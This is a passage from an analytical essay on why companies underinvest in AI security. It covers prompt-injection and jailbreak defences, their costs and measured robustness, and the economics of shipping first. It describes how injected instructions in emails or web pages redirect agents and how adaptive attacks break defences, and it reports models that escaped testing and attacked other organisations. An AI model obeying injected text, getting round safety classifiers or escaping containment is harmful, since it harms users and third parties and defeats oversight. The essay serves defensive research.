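Agents weaken the premise about access most clearly. An assistant that reads email accepts input from anyone who knows the address, and one that browses the web accepts it from anyone with a website. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients or training data, and needs little technical skill because an injection can be an ordinary sentence. Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that real attackers prefer simple methods, once a reason to worry less about models, is therefore a reason to worry more about agents.

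The number of potential victims also matters. An injection may work against everyone who uses the same assistant, whereas an attack on one firm's forecasting model works only on that model. Suppose a criminal pays $150 for a tool that hijacks 0.5% of the agents it reaches and earns $50 from each hijacked agent. The criminal breaks even after reaching 600 agents, the size of a small mailing list. Switching from phishing to injections makes sense only if injections earn more than phishing the same 600 people would, and Proofpoint's evidence suggests that in mid-2026 they usually did not. That comparison will change as people let agents read more of their messages, because fewer people will see phishing emails and more agents will see injections.

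The claim that most criminals prefer other routes may still be true, but it no longer justifies low spending on security, at least for systems that read strangers' text and can act on it. The potential loss has grown with the agents' permissions, and last year's incidents are a poor guide to future ones because the attack is getting cheaper to carry out. Google itself expects injections to increase in both scale and sophistication. A company that waits for a long record of thefts will decide how much access to give its agents before it knows how much damage that access can cause.

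The argument holds up well for many older systems. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes the case for models that look for intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons: intruders can't see the model's gradients, the system isn't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and the measurements it uses depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. It therefore considers most defences against gradient-based attacks not worthwhile. It also says nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using such an attack, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Attackers can still practically use simple changes against these systems without knowing anything about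 the model, and companies should test for them.

People have always had a reason to evade spam filters, phishing detectors and copyright detectors, so the argument for low priority only ever justified ignoring more exotic attacks.

A forecasting model that reads only its firm's own accounts needs almost no defence until someone connects it to an assistant that also reads suppliers' emails. The person who connects them may not know that the decision to leave the model largely undefended depended on keeping outsiders' text away from it.

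## The view that defences cost too much and do not hold

A company may know about the attacks and expect to face them, yet spend little on defences because the available ones make its product worse and still fail to stop the attacks. On this view, developers would make their models robust if they had a good way to do it. A bank, for example, might well refuse a less accurate model, as one practitioner interviewed by Mink and colleagues expected.

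Both complaints began with image classifiers. With language models, the costs are of different kinds, and some of them have fallen quickly.

### Why adversarial training is expensive

The best-studied defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss as small as possible, where the loss L measures how wrong an answer is. In adversarial training, the developer minimises the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce:

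minimise over θ: E[max over allowed changes d of L(x+d, y; θ)].

The training program takes a batch of images, searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, and adjusts the parameters so the model does better on the altered images. It has to search again for every batch because the worst changes depend on the model's current parameters.

The search usually takes several steps, and each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step. A ten-step search therefore makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. *Generalist++* (2025) tested a variant of the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and cut the search from ten steps to three to save computation. It reports that the computation required still limits the use of adversarial training at this scale.

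The method also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. A standard model uses any pattern that improves its predictions, including ones too faint for a person to notice. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small change, so a robust model has to ignore such patterns and loses the information they carry.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument precise with an artificial task, in which a classifier has to predict a label y, either +1 or −1, from many features. The first feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the other d features is a random number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

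Each of these weak features alone predicts the label hardly better than a coin toss, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d, where d is the number of weak features. With 10,000 of them, η can be as small as 0.03.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is tiny compared with the random variation in each feature, but it moves the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy. They now look exactly as they would if the example had the opposite label. The first feature, at +1 or −1, barely moves. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has

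robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

To see why, take an attacked example with true label +1 and a correct first feature. Its first feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. An ordinary example with label −1 looks the same when its first feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of ordinary examples. A classifier that makes errors on only 1% of all ordinary examples can misjudge at most a fifth of that 5%, so it must predict −1 at least four times out of five for this combination. It therefore gets at most a fifth of these attacked examples right. Since they make up 95% of all attacked examples, that is at most 19% of the total. If the classifier made its errors on other examples instead, its robust accuracy would be even lower.

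More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. But the theorem still allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust, since one that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. In this task, a developer can give up about four points of ordinary accuracy to raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%, which would be well worth it for anyone who expects to be attacked often.

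### Whether real images are like this

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not have this problem. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the closest training images from different categories were 0.212 apart, while the usual tests let attackers change each pixel by at most 0.031.

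If images in different categories are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each image to the category with the nearest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r can't bring it closer to another category than to its own, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to such attacks. Yang and colleagues found that four image collections were separated widely enough, once they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy pictures. They put the separation at three to seven times the size of the usual attack, although by their figures it is 36 times for one collection.

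They concluded that training methods caused the trade-off. Robustly trained models did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique against this problem, often improved both ordinary and robust accuracy.

However, building the ideal classifier in this reply requires knowing where every possible image of each category lies, and a developer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proved that, for a dataset of any size, some tasks have a perfectly robust classifier and a perfectly accurate one that is easy to learn, yet any learning method will average less than 51% robust accuracy on them, about as good as guessing between two labels. These tasks are artificial too, so neither side's theorem shows what is possible for photographs.

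### What robustness costs in image classifiers now

The measured trade-off has shrunk since the arguments of 2018 and 2020, but it has not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robustly trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy for robust models that had an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design. It also gives the results of the most robust model in each test.

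| Test and allowed change | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Same model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every colour value by up to 3% | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), up to 3% | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, up to 1.6% | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

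Bunzel also gives a larger loss for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, which includes comparisons with models that are only similar in design. That figure is probably too high, because the 20.21-point gap published for the most robust CIFAR-100 model implies a comparison with an accuracy of 95.34%, which Bunzel lists elsewhere as a CIFAR-10 result.

Progress on the first of these tests has been slow. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) noted that the best robust accuracy had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000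 years on 25,000 advanced chips. It also found that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label, so even an ideal model would not score 100%.

Whether a company should accept this loss of accuracy depends on how often its model is attacked. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model had 93.87% accuracy on normal images and 0% under attack, while a robust one had 84.69% and 52.32%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one input in 570. Attacks probably make up less than 15% of inputs for most image classifiers, but they could easily exceed one in 570 for some, such as filters for banned pictures.

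### Wrongly refused requests and added computation

Adversarial training builds robustness into the model itself. Developers can also use a second model to check a language model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic has published the overhead of two generations of one such system, constitutional classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from the written rules for what the classifiers should allow and block, which another model uses to generate training examples.

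Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first generation of these classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in their training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. These figures don't include delay, but the classifier checks an answer while the model writes it, so users don't have to wait for the whole answer.

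However, these drawbacks are those of a later version of the system than the one outsiders attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The earlier prototype withstood those attacks but refused many more harmless requests. The later version faced only automated tests in that paper. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had found one universal jailbreak, an attack strategy that works for most questions on a subject.

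Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then reduced the computation in stages in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the check on the user's input with one that reads the answer together with the question. This made jailbreaks harder but required more computation, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the heavier one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already calculated while writing its answer. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic on for further checking.

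| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Answer read with question | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's reported fortyfold saving is relative to the expensive system in the second row. Compared with the first generation, the saving is about 29-fold, which is still large for a year's work. If the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add about 1%.

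How much refusals fell is less certain. The final system refused 0.05% of requests, which the researchers compare with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the researchers' own table lists the first generation's rate as 0.073%, so the rate could have fallen nearly eightfold or only by about a third.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Attackers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system had been as vulnerable as the first generation, they would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

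These classifiers cover a few subjects that ordinary users rarely ask about. A filter for a more common subject, such as computer security, would have to distinguish attackers from the many legitimate users who ask similar questions, and its refusals would probably be harder to reduce.

### Useful text that defences discard

The usual tests of defences against prompt injection miss one kind of failure. If a web page contains a planted instruction, a model can obey it, treat it as part of the text or ignore it. The tests count both of the last two as successful defence, but a model asked to translate the page does the job badly if it silently leaves the instruction out.

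*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces 1,168 examples that show whether a model obeys an attacker's inserted instruction, treats it as part of the text, or ignores it. In one, the user asks for every university named in a text, and the attacker has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has obeyed the attacker. One that includes Stanford in its list has treated the question as part of the text, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored the question.

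The researchers define security as the share of examples in which the model does not obey, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore. None of the 48 combinations of model, setting and defence scored high on both. An undefended Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had 96.5% fidelity and 47.8% security. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to injected requests, raised security to 99.3% but lowered fidelity to 71.0%.

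That makes the defence seem to hurt performance more than it did, because any answer that doesn't ignore the planted text counts as faithful, even if it is useless. The full results for two Llama models show this.

| Model and defence | Obeyed the attacker | Treated the injection as text | Ignored it | Matched neither correct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 52.2% | 57.1% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
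| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta SecAlign | 0.7% | 70.1% | 29.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% | 8.6% |

A model can obey an instruction and also treat it as text, so the first column overlaps with the others. Under attack, Meta SecAlign increased the share of examples in which the models handled the text correctly. DefensiveTokens, another defence, achieved similar security mostly by discarding text. A buyer who saw only attack success rates would think the two defences almost equally good. All the examples contained a planted instruction, so the study can't show how much either defence worsens a model's handling of ordinary documents.

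Further training recovered much of the lost text. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller Meta SecAlign model with a ranking that put treating an injection as text first, ignoring it second and obeying it last. On document editing, which the extra training did not include, the share of injections the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share it obeyed stayed around 1%.

Poor training data can also make a defended model refuse harmless requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. After one kind of defensive training, a Llama 3 model refused the second question 90% of the time, up from 4%, but refused the first only 6% of the time. Attacks in defensive training data often come at the end of a prompt, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests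 that came late. The models tested were older open ones, and security does not require such refusals.

### Tasks that a secure agent cannot complete

It is harder to defend an agent without making it less useful, because agents often need to act on what they read. In a smaller test with 252 tool-using scenarios, Hermon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted every injection, but ignored between 27% and 47% of them altogether instead of treating them as text. Meta SecAlign raised the share of injections that Llama 3.3 70B resisted from 72.2% to 98.0%, but lowered its fidelity from 44.0% to 31.7%. The injections in both tests were fixed in advance, so these security figures do not apply to a persistent attacker.

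Another approach is to accept that the model may be fooled and limit what a fooled model can do. In CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and elsewhere, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return information, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break its rules. An email containing injected instructions can still make the second model return a false date, but it can't add a step to the plan that forwards the user's files.

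Preventing untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions also rules out some useful work. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report has followed an injected instruction if the user wanted a summary, but has done its task if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Under this restriction, an agent could not do the second task, follow a repair guide or deal with whatever customers ask for by email.

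Such limits also leave gaps. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may later treat a malicious rule saved in its long-term memory as trusted guidance. An attacker may also write from a trusted source, such as a colleague's account. And a plan that permits only a summary can't ensure that the summary is accurate, since injected text may distort it without triggering a forbidden action.

### Whether defences survive determined attackers

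Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences, for language models as well as for images. The newest results are better. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested defences for the open model Qwen3.6-27B by training a separate attacking model against each defended version. They counted an example as broken if any of ten attempts succeeded.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Examples broken |
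|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 94.0% |
| Training with one score for each answer | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% |

Meta SecAlign, which cut the share of fixed injections that Llama models obeyed to less than 1%, offered almost no protection here. This result supports the complaint that defences fail. But SecOPD reduced the failures by about 90% against the same kind of attacker and kept the model's usefulness within a few percentage points of the original.

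The improvement comes from rating each word or word fragment of the model's answer during training, whereas earlier methods rated the answer as a whole. The defended model answers a request whose material contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model, given the same request without the injection, then rates each piece of the answer by how likely the copy would have been to write it. If the answer does the user's task but also follows the attacker's instructions, training can encourage the part that does the task and discourage the part that follows the attacker.

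A later adaptive attack may do better than 9%. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, SecOPD was only slightly better than Meta SecAlign against fixed injections (4.7% compared with 5.5%). Results also depend on the choice of test. Chang and colleagues found that most of the nine sets of test cases they examined covered only a small part of the range of possible injections. When they varied 40 existing cases, they found successful attacks that the originals had missed.

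A defence may appear never to fail because of how a test counts failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reported that every defence relying on the model itself eventually broke, while a simple filter on its output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts to extract three secrets. The filter blocked answers that contained the protected text word for word, and the researchers counted a leak only if a secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase appeared verbatim. A disguised secret could therefore have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Swept AI, whose staff co-wrote the paper, sells tools for checking such defences.

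The general idea is still sound, because ordinary software that blocks payments to unapproved accounts will block them however persuasive the injected text is. This approach works best when the developer can specify exactly what must not happen, which is easy for payments and hard for misleading summaries.

Even a successful attack may give the attacker worse answers to hard questions than an undefended model would. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The loss varies between jailbreaks, so a developer can't rely on it.

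### Which costs would remain

Engineering can remove many of the drawbacks that companies complain about. Better training data should stop a model from refusing the second of two exam questions, and Hermon and colleagues recovered much of the text that a defence had discarded. Anthropic improved the design of its defence, which now needs too little computing to explain why a developer with similar resources would leave those subjects unguarded.

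Other costs are inherent. Some text is ambiguous, and any rule for handling it will sometimes be wrong. Hermon and colleagues express this with a simple formula. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack and C_fid the cost of dropping legitimate text. A system should drop the passage when

α > C_fid/(C_fid + C_sec).

Suppose that dropping a legitimate passage costs $10. A translation service that loses $1 by obeying an attack should drop a passage only when it is more than 91% sure that the passage is an attack. A payment agent that loses $1,000 by obeying one should drop any passage with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack, so it will throw away a lot of harmless text. Better detection would leave fewer passages in doubt, but the same trade-off would apply to those that remained.

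Defences can also prevent an agent from doing tasks in which its actions depend on strangers' text, and this loss is also partly inherent. A developer can reduce it by asking the user to approve each sensitive step, but this interrupts the user. For image classifiers, the evidence doesn't yet show how much of the accuracy loss is inherent. Years of work have reduced it, but the best robust models are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on harder tests.

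The lack of a perfect defence is still not a good reason to spend little. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the company's best budget was $347,000, even though that left a 4.5% chance of a breach. A partial defence is most valuable when the damage grows with the number of successful attacks.

Partial defences are much less useful when attempts are free and one successful attack would be ruinous. A 9% failure rate is far too high for an agent that can empty a company's bank account. The sensible response is to withhold that permission or require a person's approval, which limits what the agent can do rather than adding expense. A company that cites the weakness of defences but still grants the permission has put capability ahead of security.

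The cost argument is more convincing for smaller firms. Anthropic could afford to develop its classifiers, pay outsiders to attack them and try again. The cheapest part of the final system uses the protected model's internal calculations, which a company that rents the model through an online service usually can't see. Such a company depends on the supplier to build this kind of defence and switch it on.

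## The view that the incentives reward shipping first

According to the economic account of weak security, a developer often knows about the attacks, expects them and can afford a defence, yet earns more by releasing its product without one. Those who could prevent an attack may not pay for the damage, buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, and an early product can win the market before a safer one is ready.

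*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) made this argument about ordinary computer systems. Anderson later wrote in *Security Economics* that many people regard that paper as the start of the field.

### Who pays when security fails

Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

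*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) explains that British bank staff knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. Liability can therefore affect both the size of a company's security budget and how well the company uses it, so a large budget does not prove that security is good.

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Anderson borrowed the economist Hal Varian's example of computer owners who might pay $100 for software that protects their own machines but would hardly pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

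The size of the externality in AI depends on the attack. If someone copies a model by querying it, the developer bears the loss. If a web page hijacks an agent, the harm falls on the user or the deployer, who can at least switch suppliers. The victims of a jailbreak may have no dealings with the developer, like the European banks and town halls that a criminal attacked with a jailbroken agent in 2026.

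### How much less a firm spends when others bear the loss

In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a firm faced a 20% chance of losing $10 million and did best by spending about $347,000 on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of that model that separates the firm's private loss from the loss to everyone else. Write Lₚ for the private part. The firm now chooses its spending z to minimise

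vLₚ/(az + 1) + z,

which gives z = (√(avLₚ) − 1)/a, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose the firm bears only $2 million of the $10 million loss. With v = 0.2 and a = 0.00001, avLₚ is 4 and its square root is 2, so the firm's best spending falls from $347,000 to $100,000. The chance of a breach rises from 4.5% to 0.2/2, or 10%. The firm saves about $137,000 in expected costs, while other people's expected losses rise by about $442,000.

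| Share of the loss the firm bears | Its best spending | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to everyone, including the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $347,000 | 4.5% | $794,000 |
| 50% | $216,000 | 6.3% | $849,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | 10% | $1.10 million |
| 10% | $41,000 | 14.1% | $1.46 million |
| 5% | $0 | 20% | $2.00 million |

A firm that bears half the loss causes only about 7% more total cost than one that bears all of it. The extra cost becomes serious when the firm's share is small, and a firm that bears 5% or less spends nothing on security. So an externality alone doesn't establish that a developer spends far too little, and one would also need to know roughly what share of the loss it bears.

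### What buyers cannot see

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows the quality. In Anderson's version of the example, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart might offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse, so only lemons remain on sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

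Akerlof's own model has an even worse outcome. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars worth less than p to them, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for it, so the market disappears, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

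Software vendors can choose the quality of what they sell, unlike owners of used cars. Suppose that hardening an agent costs $20 per user a year and saves each user $50 in expected losses. If the vendor raised the price by $30, both sides would be better off. But a competitor can skip the work, claim the same security and charge the same price. Anderson and Moore conclude that buyers have no reason to pay more for protection they can't verify, and that vendors therefore have little reason to supply it. Vendors often don't know how secure their products are either.

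Published test results only partly solve this problem for AI. In the browser-agent tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked almost equally safe against a single attempt, but Kimi K2 proved much weaker once the attacker revised its injections. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt figures would have no reason to pay more for GPT-5.5.

Outside evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson warned that a vendor who pays for the evaluation will look for the most lenient evaluator. The Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, never proved satisfactory in the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

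Anderson also observed that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from famous suppliers, because doing so is least likely to get them fired if something goes wrong. This may partly explain why many British businesses worry little about security when they buy from large or established companies, though they may also trust those companies.

Weak security seems to have lost AI suppliers few customers among firms that had not adopted AI by early 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked 193 British businesses with no plans to use AI what had stopped them. Forty-four percent saw no need for it, and only 6% mentioned concerns about the security of AI systems. Firms considering agents that can make payments may well be more cautious.

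### Why it pays to be early

Anderson listed three features of information technology markets that favour companies that enter early. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs a lot while further copies cost little, and customers find it expensive to switch. A company can fix a security flaw after launch, but if it launches late it may lose the market for good. Anderson therefore considered the approach "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

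A company building a platform also has to attract outside developers, and security can make those developers' work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft released Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Anderson and Moore add that platform companies commonly ignore security while building their market position, then add too much later to lock their customers in.

The comparison fits some AI products better than others. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful as more people use it, and every answer requires computing power. A company that only sends text to a model can usually change supplier without much trouble. But an agent connected to a firm's email, files and accounts is harder to replace, and makers of other software have a reason to support the most popular agent first. If the comparison does hold for agents, the temptation to launch early is strongest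 for the products most exposed to prompt injection.

Testing for longer before launch may also achieve less than one would hope. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would require 100 million hours.)

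The calculation assumes that the defender must fix bugs one at a time, though Anderson acknowledged that a single change can sometimes remove a large class of them. Withholding an AI agent's permission to make payments is one such change, because it protects the money even against injections that no tester has thought of.

### A race between two developers

Competition can lead two developers to neglect security even if both would prefer that neither did. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to ship now or harden their product first. The table gives their payoffs, A's first, in units that combine revenue, costs and any losses from attacks.

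| | B hardens first | B ships now |
|---|---|---|
| A hardens first | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ships now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Shipping gets A 4 instead of 3 if B hardens, and 2 instead of 1 if B ships. A should therefore ship in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had hardened.

With a penalty f for shipping an unhardened product, shipping yields 4 − f against a rival that hardens and 2 − f against one that ships. If f is above 1, hardening is the better choice in both cases, so both harden and neither pays the penalty. If the authorities caught only one offender in five, the penalty would have to exceed 5. Customers could achieve the same result by paying a premium of more than 1 for hardened products.

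The game assumes that the developers choose once, at the same time, and can't make a binding agreement. If they meet repeatedly, each could harden its product for as long as the other does. A developer that shipped early would then gain 1 unit now but lose 1 unit in every later round. Shipping early would not be worthwhile if the developer valued each round more than half as much as the one before. But for this arrangement to work, each developer must be able to see whether the other has really hardened its product, and the arrangement fails if one launch can win the market permanently.

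The payoffs are also made up. If hardening takes a week and early entry is worth little, shipping first may not be the better choice.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which n teams can sacrifice safety to be the first to build transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

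Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en),

and if this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. If two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

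These percentages don't apply to ordinary security failures, because a disaster in this model ruins the winner too. That gives every team some reason for caution, while a developer whose customers bear the loss has less. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a race closer to the ship-or-harden game, in which safe developers pay more and move more slowly, but the risk still falls on the developer that takes it.

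Developers won't necessarily be careful just because they would share the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two competitors who would both be hurt by a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The harm therefore doesn't affect how each one compares its options, and they race however large the catastrophe would be.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the externality from that of the contest for the market. In the main scenario, three leading developers racing at full speed pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch that period to 69 months. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.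 Removing it after the externality closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65%. In a scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

These results don't measure how strongly companies compete, because Gan assumed that racing developers devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of competition in the model to make this their best choice. The harm in the model is a loss of control over AI, not an attack by outsiders. The finding most relevant to security is that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

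### Evidence of launch pressure

The models explain why a rational developer might neglect security. The best evidence on whether real developers neglect it for this reason comes from inside the companies.

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had ignored warnings from two employees, in a story other newspapers also carried. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the employees wrote in emails that they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months after the warnings, OpenAI models escaped from testing and attacked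 other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

This is a documented case of a release date taking precedence over a security concern, but the concern was about containing OpenAI's own models, not protecting them from attackers. The reports also don't show that better monitoring would have prevented the escape, or that fear of a competitor was the reason for the release date.

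A few days later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*. In three and a half years at the company, he had written the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

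The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson also criticised "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. This resembles the practice of shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3. But AI developers have a better justification for it than commercial haste, because testers can't try every attack in advance and some weaknesses appear only in real use. The justification is stronger if the early release is small and the system can't do much harm.

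Robinson's account deserves weight because he worked on the launches, but he blamed the company's culture, which may or may not result from competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions several safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 and also complained that commercial timelines came before safety. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and most of this testimony concerns one company.

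Opet (2025), chief information security officer of the bank JPMorganChase, a large software customer, also wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that fierce competition had led software providers to put rapid feature development ahead of robust security. The bank's suppliers had suffered a number of security incidents over the previous three years, and it had cut some of them off from its systems. Opet named AI agents among the services that were spreading the risk.

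Opet was in a position to know the facts about the incidents and the bank's response. His explanation of why suppliers neglected security is an inference about other companies' motives, and a customer has an interest in blaming its suppliers. The inference is still plausible, since he deals with many suppliers.

### Suppliers and customers who rely on each other

Sometimes neither the company that makes a model nor the company that uses it takes responsibility for security. Some of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed left security to their suppliers, and 10 of the 28 rented machine learning as an online service. Yet customers often don't tell suppliers what security they want. In the British survey from early 2024, 47% of firms with fewer than ten employees expected no particular security feature from AI companies.

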